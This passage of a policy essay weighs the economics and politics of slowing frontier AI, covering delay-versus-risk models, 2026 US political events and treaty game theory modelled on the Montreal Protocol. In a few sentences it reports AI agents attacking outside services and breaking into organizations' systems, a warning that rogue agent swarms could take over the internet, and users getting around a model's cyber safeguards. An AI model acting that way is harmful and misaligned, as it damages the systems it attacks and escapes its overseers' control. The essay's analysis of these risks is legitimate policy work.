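At a 10 percent risk, waiting one more year is justified only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2.2 percentage points. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it by only 1 point, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is about a year and a half. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is a little over nine years, by which time the risk is 19 percent.

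Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." His argument is a stronger objection to a long delay than to limits in general.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later when it mattered. Work could move to less careful developers. Computing power could build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. A longer wait would prolong other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as new bioweapons. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to lose from waiting, because they have less time left or more to gain from a better world. Binder (2021),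 in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed AI risk against other dangers and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of those alive. The model uses 2.5 percent because it assumes a constant death rate, which has to be that high for people to have an average of 40 years left. In reality, most people will die decades from now. With the actual figure, a one-year delay at a 10 percent risk has to lower the risk by only about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is close to the results from Jones's model when AI halves mortality.

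The analysis also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely. In a LessWrong discussion of the analysis, a critic worried that people would use it to support faster development even though it was "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems." Bostrom answered that he does not endorse its standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a sensible view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, older than most people alive, so on Bostrom's account he has more to gain from speed than most, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

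### How much risk would a delay remove?

The benefit of slowing down AI depends largely on what safety research achieves in the extra time. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research followed by normal development cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent or less. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because dangerous models are in use for longer. In that case, restricting companies' research to a small share of their computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and making them use older models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because companies would resume with more chips and get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that faster progress is not itself more dangerous. Gan notes that nobody has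 measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by Jones, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The AI Futures Project uses 75 percent as an example for development at full speed, and suggests that good regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent. Others question the arguments behind such numbers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that traditional arguments for existential risk may get less support than their proponents assume from the claim that people would be unable to switch off a dangerous AI.

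This disagreement matters more than the one about AI's economic value. In Jones's model, if γ is 2 and AI does not lengthen lives, a one-year delay must cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points to justify its cost. A delay that cut the risk from 10 to 8 percent would bring benefits worth about ten times its cost. If it cut the risk from 1 to 0.9 percent, the benefits would be worth half the cost. For someone who puts the risk at 0.05 percent, a one-year delay would not be worth its cost even if it made AI completely safe.

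The EPA's case for cutting CFCs would have held even if its estimates had contained big errors. People who agree about AI's benefits can still reach opposite conclusions about delaying it, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that risk.

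## How do AI's economic stakes affect the politics of limiting it?

Even a limit that is worth its cost can fail if the people who would lose from it can block it. David Sacks described this problem in May 2026, two months after he stepped down as President Trump's adviser on AI. "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," he wrote, according to Bove, adding that stopping AI progress would be like "halting the U.S. economy."

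Sacks assumed that AI was responsible for most growth and that voters would punish a government for giving growth up. The first assumption was exaggerated. In the months he cited, AI-related investment accounted for closer to a quarter of growth than three-quarters, and much of that investment could continue under a limit on training, because companies would still need data centers to serve customers. But officials can act on an exaggerated figure, and Sacks made the same argument at a meeting with technology executives and lawmakers while he was still in office. The results of the November 2026 midterm elections went against the second assumption.

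### Election spending and access to officials

AI companies and their investors spend on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors.

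The strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI industry's version went wrong. Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter regulation, came to his defense. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not go to elections.

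Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. His loss in the June primary may have frightened other lawmakers, although he had more AI money behind him than against him and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

After that race, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the industry spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, but Republicans did badly overall, so AI money may have made little difference either way. OpenAI's chief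 executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The two networks spent $79 million on House and Senate races, less than the big technology companies' projected capital spending for a single hour of 2026. The industry had much at stake and could have afforded far more, but campaign finance observers told Sledge that it held back because the public had turned against it.

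Direct access to the president may matter more than election spending. On September 14, at the height of a public dispute over slowing AI, Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as a hoax in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference. Huang runs Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and also considers them overblown.

### Shares, growth and long-term contracts

Households could resist a limit because they own shares. If their holdings resemble the whole market, they have about $10 trillion in the seven companies leading the data center boom. A limit that halved those companies' value would cost households $5 trillion and, by the rule of thumb that Bivens uses, cut their spending by about 0.3 percent of GDP.

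The political effect is probably weaker than these totals suggest, because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares. Pensions spread the exposure more widely, and taxpayers may have to cover losses in pension funds for teachers or police officers. But few voters would connect that bill, years later, with a limit on AI.

Governments have a more immediate reason to worry. In 2025 the US economy added only 156,000 jobs, Bove reports, and manufacturing lost nearly 110,000. The Trump administration had promised an industrial revival, and AI investment was one of the few parts of the economy that was booming. Furman estimates that the end of the boom would reduce growth by half a percentage point. The economy would still grow, but a president with 2 percent growth would not want to lose a quarter of it.

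Communities that host data centers gain less from the boom. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, predicted that data centers would create 4.7 million temporary jobs but only about 700,000 permanent ones. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that the local benefits of a typical large data center shrink substantially once construction ends. Some states also pay to attract data centers. In Texas, the cost of a sales tax exemption is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to a research group cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

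Long-term contracts add to the resistance because AI companies signed them expecting sales to keep growing. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 come to roughly $108 billion a year, a third more than its annualized revenue in October 2026. If a limit stopped its revenue from growing, Anthropic would have to renegotiate or default, and its landlords, lenders and suppliers would share the loss. Each contract gives more companies a reason to oppose a strict limit, so limits become harder to pass the longer the boom continues.

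A limit on training alone would harm suppliers of new chips more than data center owners. The owners could keep serving customers, but chip suppliers' sales depend on continued expansion.

### The dispute of September 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI causing human extinction above 10 percent. Their warnings came soon after AI agents made by OpenAI attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

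In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that he still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and urged other companies to do the same. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Anthropic's head of public policy had asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

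Amodei's rivals agreed with him within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right," and that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then agreed too. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

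On Monday, September 14, the first trading day after these announcements, shares in chip companies fell the most, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). But an index of those companies was still up nearly 60 percent for the year, and the S&P 500 was only about 2 percent below its record. Analysts still expected the five largest cloud companies to spend about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027. One investor wanted to see canceled orders before believing in a slowdown. Another thought a credible safety framework could make long-term AI investments easier to finance, and that the real danger was "regulatory overreaction."

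Investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates that week, so the fall in share prices is a poor measure of what a slowdown would cost them. It still suggests they either doubted the slowdown would happen or thought a mild one would do little damage.

Trump refused to support an AI slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Sacks told AI companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

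Congress did not act. Members urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session so they could respond, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. But the parties were divided, elections were seven weeks away, and congressional leaders had no firm plan.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The one-page document sets out four levels of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding," which means nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, he backed a rapid expansion of data centers and said he planned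 to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord included outside evaluation, one of the cheaper measures Anthropic had asked for. It left out a slower pace of development and a law letting the government block a model, either of which could have reduced companies' sales. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start."

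The White House set the accord's first deadlines on December 3, Reuters reported. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

### Who wants limits

Voters were far more hostile to AI than Sacks had hoped. In the November midterms, data centers lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures passed in ten states, and voters were concerned about electricity bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

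AI's economic importance can work against the industry, as it did in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium on new data centers. James Talarico won a Senate seat there after calling for an end to data centers' sales tax exemption. A community organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centers while it closed schools for lack of money. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, also adopted the call for a moratorium and won reelection.

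Limiting CFCs cost each buyer so little that few resisted. With AI, both sides face large and obvious losses. A limit would hurt chipmakers, investors and data center owners, while continued expansion hurts people who live near data centers, pay higher electricity bills or fear for their jobs. Because these people are spread across many towns and occupations, they can win local votes and state elections even though the industry has far more money.

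A town can reject a data center without wanting to limit AI. It might object just as strongly to a warehouse that raised its electricity bills, and a developer it turns away can build elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for an indefinite moratorium, argues that voters want more than local restrictions. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) cites polls from September in which Americans across the political spectrum favored a pause in AI development. He adds that most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Krueger has chosen polls that help his case, and people can tell a pollster they support a pause without giving anything up. Even so, this is much more support than we would expect if voters cared mainly about AI's contribution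 to growth.

Some Democrats now want to go further in limiting AI than the AI companies do. Representative Yassamin Ansari said after the election that a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence should be the party's top priorities when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If Trump vetoed such a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

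On November 30, Amodei (2026) offered a milder program in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. But Amodei calls pausing or stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland (2026) argues in a reply for the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years.

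### Could AI companies gain from limits, as DuPont did?

DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because it earned little from them and expected to earn more from the substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have no other product that could replace their revenue from AI. A limit could help them only if it let them keep selling most of what they sell now and put their competitors at a disadvantage.

Mandatory testing and audits could favor large companies over new ones, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford a large compliance department and a new company may not. Rules could also stop developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture," meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from rivals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting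 to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, instead accuse the companies of wanting a slowdown because they are spending their cash quickly. Amodei had suggested letting the biggest AI companies coordinate their pace, which Wimbish and Dayen warn would create a cartel. Their concern makes economic sense. A company that cuts its spending on new models while its rivals keep going will lose customers. If they all cut back together, each saves money and keeps its market position, and computers that had been training new models can serve paying customers instead.

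A long freeze would be much worse for them, because competition would push prices down while they still had to pay for data centers. So a company that cared only about money might support a mild slowdown that also bound its competitors, and oppose a pause. Amodei's position is close to this, but someone could also hold it because he believed that AI was dangerous, that it could cure diseases, and that China would overtake the United States during a long pause. We can't tell from his policy alone which motive matters more.

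The companies' other actions are more informative. Amodei was calling for regulation by 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. Anthropic has also asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's models, and it called for a slowdown shortly before selling shares to the public, when it had good reason to promise rapid growth. Its listing prospectus, which leaked two weeks later, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Basu. That warning is weaker evidence, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic would gain from some of the measures it wants. For example, blocking sales of advanced chips to China would cost Nvidia revenue and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

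OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with support for limits. Altman endorsed a slower pace while Brockman, the company's president, was financing the campaign against state regulation, though Brockman gave his own money and may disagree with Altman. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But on the day of the White House accord, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

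Sacks also argued that the companies fear lawsuits because their products could enable a very damaging cyberattack. They probably do, but that does not make their concern about safety less genuine. Liability law exists partly to give companies a financial reason to prevent harm.

The closest parallel to DuPont may be a chip company such as Nvidia. Krueger and his coauthors propose replacing today's AI chips with ones that can run approved models but cannot train new ones. People could keep using existing AI, and a law requiring the switch would create a large market for replacement chips, much as the Montreal Protocol created one for new refrigerants. Nvidia would be well placed to supply those chips. But demand for its current chips is booming, whereas CFCs had been a poor business for a decade when DuPont came to support limiting them. Nvidia might become more interested in making the replacements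 if its sales slowed or if it came to expect strict regulation anyway.

### Economic stakes, China and disbelief

Three explanations for American inaction are easy to confuse. Officials may refuse to limit AI because it is worth too much, because they fear China would overtake the United States, or because they don't believe it is very dangerous.

A June 2026 episode helps to separate them. The White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around their protections against cyberattacks. The government used its powers over exports, as it had no law specific to AI safety. AI was about as important to the economy in June as in September, and China was just as much of a rival, but the government acted because it believed in this particular danger. Briefly banning one company's models cost far less than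 slowing the whole industry would have. Still, the episode suggests that disbelief explains a good deal of Trump's refusal in September.

Rivalry with China matters most for people who take the risk seriously. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over authoritarian governments, because Chinese projects would pull ahead after that. He would presumably accept a longer slowdown if China joined it. Trump also cited the rivalry as a reason not to slow down, but since he considered the danger a hoax, he might have rejected a slowdown even without Chinese competition.

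These explanations also overlap. China's progress worries American officials partly because AI is so valuable economically and militarily. The money involved can also encourage people to disbelieve the warnings. Trump treated the idea that regulation could bankrupt AI companies as evidence that their leaders could not mean what they said. Huang and Sacks, who also reject the warnings, have built their careers on selling and investing in technology. But financial interest does not determine what people believe, since Amodei and Altman have as much to lose as almost anyone and still say that the danger is real.

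On their own, economic stakes best explain the kind of limits the government has been willing to accept. It has asked companies for audits and safety teams, which cost them little, and has not limited their growth. The stakes explain less about Congress, where party divisions and the approaching election were enough to prevent action in September. Lawmakers who feared the industry's money also have less reason to now, because in November the industry failed to win the competitive race it had spent the most on.

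## How do the stakes change the room for an international agreement?

A US government that wanted to limit AI would still hesitate to do it alone, for fear that China would pull ahead. Much therefore depends on whether states that value AI highly could agree to limit it together. The size of the stakes matters less than how much states would gain from a limit relative to what they would give up, and how soon they could catch each other cheating.

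### A model with two states

Suppose two states, A and B, consider a treaty under which both limit a technology. Each would gain safety worth b and forgo benefits worth c. Without the treaty neither limits anything, and both get zero. A state accepts the treaty unaided if its b is greater than its c. If one state would gain and the other would lose, the winner can offer the loser a side payment of money, technology or access. A payment can rescue the treaty if the two states' combined gain in safety exceeds their combined loss:

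b(A) + b(B) > c(A) + c(B)

This table gives three cases, in billions of dollars:

| State A | State B | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 7 | Both accept unaided |
| 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 2 | A pays B between 2 and 4 |
| 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 13 = −5 | −1 | No payment works |

In the second case, B will accept anything above $2 billion and A will pay anything below $4 billion, so the bargaining range lies between those two figures. In the third case there is no range, because B needs more than $5 billion and A won't pay more than $4 billion.

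If we multiply every number by 1,000, both states still accept in the first case, A pays B between $2 trillion and $4 trillion in the second, and the third still fails. Each result depends on how b compares with c, which doesn't change when both are multiplied by the same number. So although AI is worth a thousand times as much as CFCs, that difference would not by itself rule out a treaty. It would do so only if the safety gained from a limit had not grown in proportion.

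The model also shows why states might need a treaty. Suppose half of each state's safety comes from its own limit and half from the other's. In the first case, A would gain $5 billion in safety by acting alone but forgo $6 billion, and B would gain $4 billion but forgo $5 billion. Each state would lose by limiting AI alone but gain if both did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The United States did not face this dilemma with CFCs, because it would have gained from acting alone. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) says the same was true of every industrial country.

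### What larger stakes do change

Higher stakes make payments between governments harder to make. A government can find $2 billion in its budget, but no government has ever paid another $2 trillion. Penalties can also become less effective. A state that keeps a treaty mainly to protect its reputation will be more tempted to cheat if the gain from cheating rises a thousandfold while the value of a good reputation stays the same.

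Larger stakes help a treaty in one way, because they can justify inspections that would be too expensive for a minor product. Monitoring that costs $1 billion would use up half of the combined gain in the second case, but it would hardly matter if the gain were $2 trillion.

Disagreement about b or c can also remove the range, even if the technology stays the same. In the second case, if B's government believes it would forgo $13 billion instead of $10 billion, it will demand more than A will pay, as in the third case. The range also disappears if A's government values the added safety at $7 billion instead of $10 billion, because A then gains only $1 billion from the treaty and cannot offer the $2 billion that B needs.

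Such disagreements are more damaging for AI because the percentage errors are far larger. If those errors stayed the same, a thousandfold increase in the stakes would not make the disagreements more damaging. American officials could disagree about the CFC treaty's benefits by a factor of ten and still support it. Forecasts of AI's benefits differ about tenfold, and estimates of its risks differ even more. A president who considers the danger a hoax sets b close to zero, and no realistic payment will persuade him.

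Governments also have reasons to misstate their views. If B would forgo $10 billion but could convince A that the figure was $11.5 billion, it could ask for $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion. A has a similar reason to play down its fear of the technology. Each then has to guess how far the other's claims are from the truth, and a wrong guess can prevent a deal that both would have accepted.

### When states would keep their promises

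No court can force a powerful state to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) provides the standard model. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt. Each then repeatedly decides whether to honor it, knowing that the agreement will end for good if the other side catches it cheating.

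Cheating brings a gain until the other side notices. After that, the cheater loses everything the agreement would have brought. A state therefore complies if the one-time gain from cheating is smaller than the discounted value of continued cooperation:

g × L < v ÷ r

Here g is the extra benefit per year from cheating, L is how many years it takes the other side to detect it and respond, v is the yearly value of the agreement compared with having none, and r is the discount rate. This is an approximation. Allowing for discounting during the delay as well, Fearon's exact condition amounts to:

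L < ln(1 + v ÷ g) ÷ r

Suppose the agreement is worth $10 billion a year to each state and the discount rate is 5 percent:

| Gain per year from cheating | Longest delay in detection that still deters it |
|---|---|
| $40 billion | 4.5 years |
| $400 billion | 6 months |
| $4 trillion | 18 days |

If the value of the agreement (v) grew as fast as the reward for cheating (g), the longest safe delay in detecting cheating would stay the same. Larger stakes require faster detection when g grows faster than v, which could easily happen with AI. If both sides agree to stop at today's models, a state that secretly trains a better one gains that model's economic value and a lead over its rival, and that lead may also have military value.

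Past agreements have often failed to catch cheating quickly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how Iran began investing in a secret nuclear program in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program until defectors revealed it. The Biological Weapons Convention banned such programs but had no inspectors. The United States later rejected a plan to verify compliance, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI companies have even more valuable secrets, so the same stakes that call for quick detection also give governments a reason to resist the inspections it would require.

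Large AI training runs may be easier to find than a weapons laboratory because they need many advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), quotes researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given model needs, which makes hidden training easier each year.

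The formula also assumes that the victim can punish the cheater by going back to competition. With AI, the cheater might by then be too far ahead for renewed competition to hurt it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A violation that stayed hidden for a year could reverse that lead.

### How many countries have to cooperate

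With more than two countries, punishing a cheater may hurt the others so much that nobody believes they would do it. Barrett examines a case in which every country that joins an agreement pays a cost, and every country in the world benefits from each one that joins. In a simple version of the model, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation is:

1 + cost of joining ÷ benefit that each member brings to every country

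If joining costs 149 and each member brings everyone a benefit of 1, the limit is 150 countries. Suppose all 150 have joined and one leaves. Each of the others now receives 149 in benefits and pays 149, so they lose nothing by ending the agreement, and their threat to do so is credible. But under full cooperation, each country gained only 1.

If joining costs a country 4 and each member brings every country a benefit of 3, full cooperation among 150 countries would give each a net gain of 446. But only two countries can sustain cooperation. If one of the 150 leaves, the others still gain too much from cooperating to stop, so each country can expect to leave without punishment. Barrett concludes that worldwide cooperation is hardest to sustain where it would do the most good.

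The limit is again a ratio, so multiplying every payoff by a thousand would not change it. For AI, the number of countries that matter is more important than the amount of money at stake. In Barrett's model, two patient countries can always sustain full cooperation, and at present the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Barrett assumes that countries are identical and detect cheating at once, so the real case is harder. But the result gives some reason to seek an agreement before more countries can build frontier models.

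### Why bargaining can delay an agreement

Even when both states want a deal and could enforce it, they may spend years arguing over its terms. In Fearon's model there are two possible deals, each of which favors one side, and both states hold out until one gives in. In equilibria where they do hold out, the average delay in years is:

D ÷ [r × (1 + n₁ + n₂ − D)]

Let the yearly benefit of cooperation be 1, let D be the part of it that the two states dispute, and let n₁ and n₂ be their yearly costs of having no agreement. If they dispute the whole benefit (D = 1) and each loses 5 a year without a deal (n₁ = n₂ = 5), the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent. If each loses only 0.5 a year, the average delay is ten years. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves both delays unchanged.

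A lower discount rate makes an agreement easier to enforce, because states care more about future cooperation. But it also gives them more reason to hold out for a better share of those future benefits. If the rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, an agreement can tolerate twice as long a delay in detecting violations, but a deal also takes twice as long to reach on average.

The model depends on states having only two deals to choose from. States that could offer any compromise and knew each other's interests might agree at once. In practice they do not know them, and Fearon shows that holding out can then prove that a state has little to lose from waiting.

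With AI, states would probably fight hardest over relative position. A cap that applied equally to everyone would preserve the American lead, while one that let China catch up first would remove it. A government that sees little danger in AI can wait a long time for the terms it prefers. Delay also does more harm with AI than it did with CFCs because, as Finke notes, ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI is improving quickly and exponentially.

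### How the Montreal Protocol brought in poorer countries

By June 1990, the 60 parties to the Montreal Protocol accounted for over 90 percent of the world's production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But about a hundred countries had not joined. Two of them, evidently China and India, had over a third of the world's population, and their people had few refrigerators and would soon want many more.

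Article 5 of the treaty already let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person delay each cut by ten years. The delay reduced what they had to give up, because they could keep their existing factories longer and wait for substitutes to become cheaper.

At the 1990 meeting in London, several developing countries said they would need more money and technology to meet the deadlines, and one wanted the technology for free. Another complained that rich countries passed laws to stop the export of ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safer kinds. The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. That extra cost is very close to the forgone benefit of using them.

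The Multilateral Fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, depended on which countries took part, so the three figures that sources give for it are compatible. The fund itself lists $160 million. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported up to $240 million, a quarter of it from the United States. Hansard (1991) records an increase to $200 million at a meeting where China announced that it would join. A UNEP draft had estimated $120 million for existing parties and another $100–120 million for a longer list that included China, India and Brazil. Britain promised at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major users joined.

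The fund's twelve three-year budgets through 2026 add up to $6.2 billion. Contributions have been somewhat lower, because some budgets include money left over from earlier years. Only $474 million of the $573 million for 2003–2005 was new, according to CSRwire's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%*. The later budgets also pay for phasing out other gases. The budgets from 1991 to 2011, which cover almost all the spending on CFCs, come to $3.2 billion.

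The fund cost the rich countries very little. The American share of its first budget was at most $60 million, while the EPA valued the treaty's benefits to the United States in the trillions. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes much of the treaty's success to the fund and technology transfer. Even so, the country expected to be a major contributor told the London meeting that the fund should not become a precedent for other negotiations.

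The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. It banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members, so a country that refused to join could not buy CFCs from members or sell them its refrigerators. The parties considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but experts found this impractical. Members never had to carry out the threat, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). The threat was credible because the ban would also have helped members by preventing CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

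In the second case of the two-state model, B loses $2 billion by joining. If staying out would cost it $3 billion in lost trade, it will join without any payment, but it will be worse off than it would have been without a treaty. Barrett warns that using trade restrictions to enforce an agreement that outsiders consider unfair could start a trade war. The Montreal Protocol was easier for poorer countries to accept because it offered money as well as threatening trade restrictions.

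The equivalent for AI would be to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept the limit. This could work well against countries that depend on imported chips. It would put less pressure on China, which already faces American restrictions on chip sales and is developing its own chips.

### What equivalent compensation for AI would cost

The fund's budgets for 1991–2011 averaged about $150 million a year, or roughly 6 percent of the world's yearly CFC sales in the late 1980s. The same share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales would be about $8 billion a year. But the fund compensated countries for their extra costs, which for AI could be far more or far less than 6 percent of sales.

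China's economy produces about $20 trillion a year. Suppose better AI models would add 1 percentage point a year to its growth. A one-year delay would then leave its output about 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, for as long as it stayed a year behind schedule. Under a freeze, the loss would grow every year:

| Basis of payment | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Same share of sales as the Multilateral Fund | $8 billion |
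| China's full loss from a one-year delay | $200 billion |
| China's full loss in the tenth year of a freeze | $2 trillion |

Even for a one-year delay, the yearly payment would be over thirty times the total the Multilateral Fund has budgeted since 1991.

This overstates what China would need, because it would gain safety too. If China valued that safety at $150 billion a year, a payment of $50 billion would be enough, and it would need no payment if it valued the safety at more than $200 billion. By the same calculation, the United States would also forgo about $330 billion a year. Adding a $50 billion payment to China would bring the total U.S. cost to about 1.2 percent of GDP, well below the 8 percent that Charles Jones's simulations supported on average.

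So a US government that took the risk seriously could find such a deal worthwhile but would struggle to defend it. The rich countries that paid into the Multilateral Fund had already decided to give up CFCs, and they were not afraid that India would use the money to overtake them. An American payment to China would help finance the country that the US government most fears losing to. The two countries might avoid payments by adjusting the limit until both preferred it to no agreement. Compensation seems more useful for countries far from the frontier, which have less to give up and less reason to hold out.

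### Offering access instead of money

A state can also offer access to the technology itself to persuade others to join. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully and how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. They suggest that an AI agreement could likewise attract members by sharing safe uses of AI.

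Access to AI models can create a bargaining range where money cannot, because it can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. A payment of $5 billion costs the giver $5 billion, but a developer can offer another copy of a trained model for little more than the cost of running it. In the earlier case, no payment works because B needs more than $5 billion and A can afford at most $4 billion. If A instead gives B access that is worth $6 billion to B and costs A $2 billion to provide, both gain from the treaty.

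Providing access would cost the giver more if the recipient would otherwise have paid for it. Private companies own the leading models, so governments would have to buy access or require companies to provide it. Some delegates raised a similar problem in London in 1990, worrying that a few companies would make exorbitant profits from CFC substitutes.

Countries might also doubt an offer of remote access to American models, because they would be giving up their own AI development in return for something Washington could withdraw. Handing over the models themselves would remove that worry, but the recipients could then modify them or strip out their safeguards.

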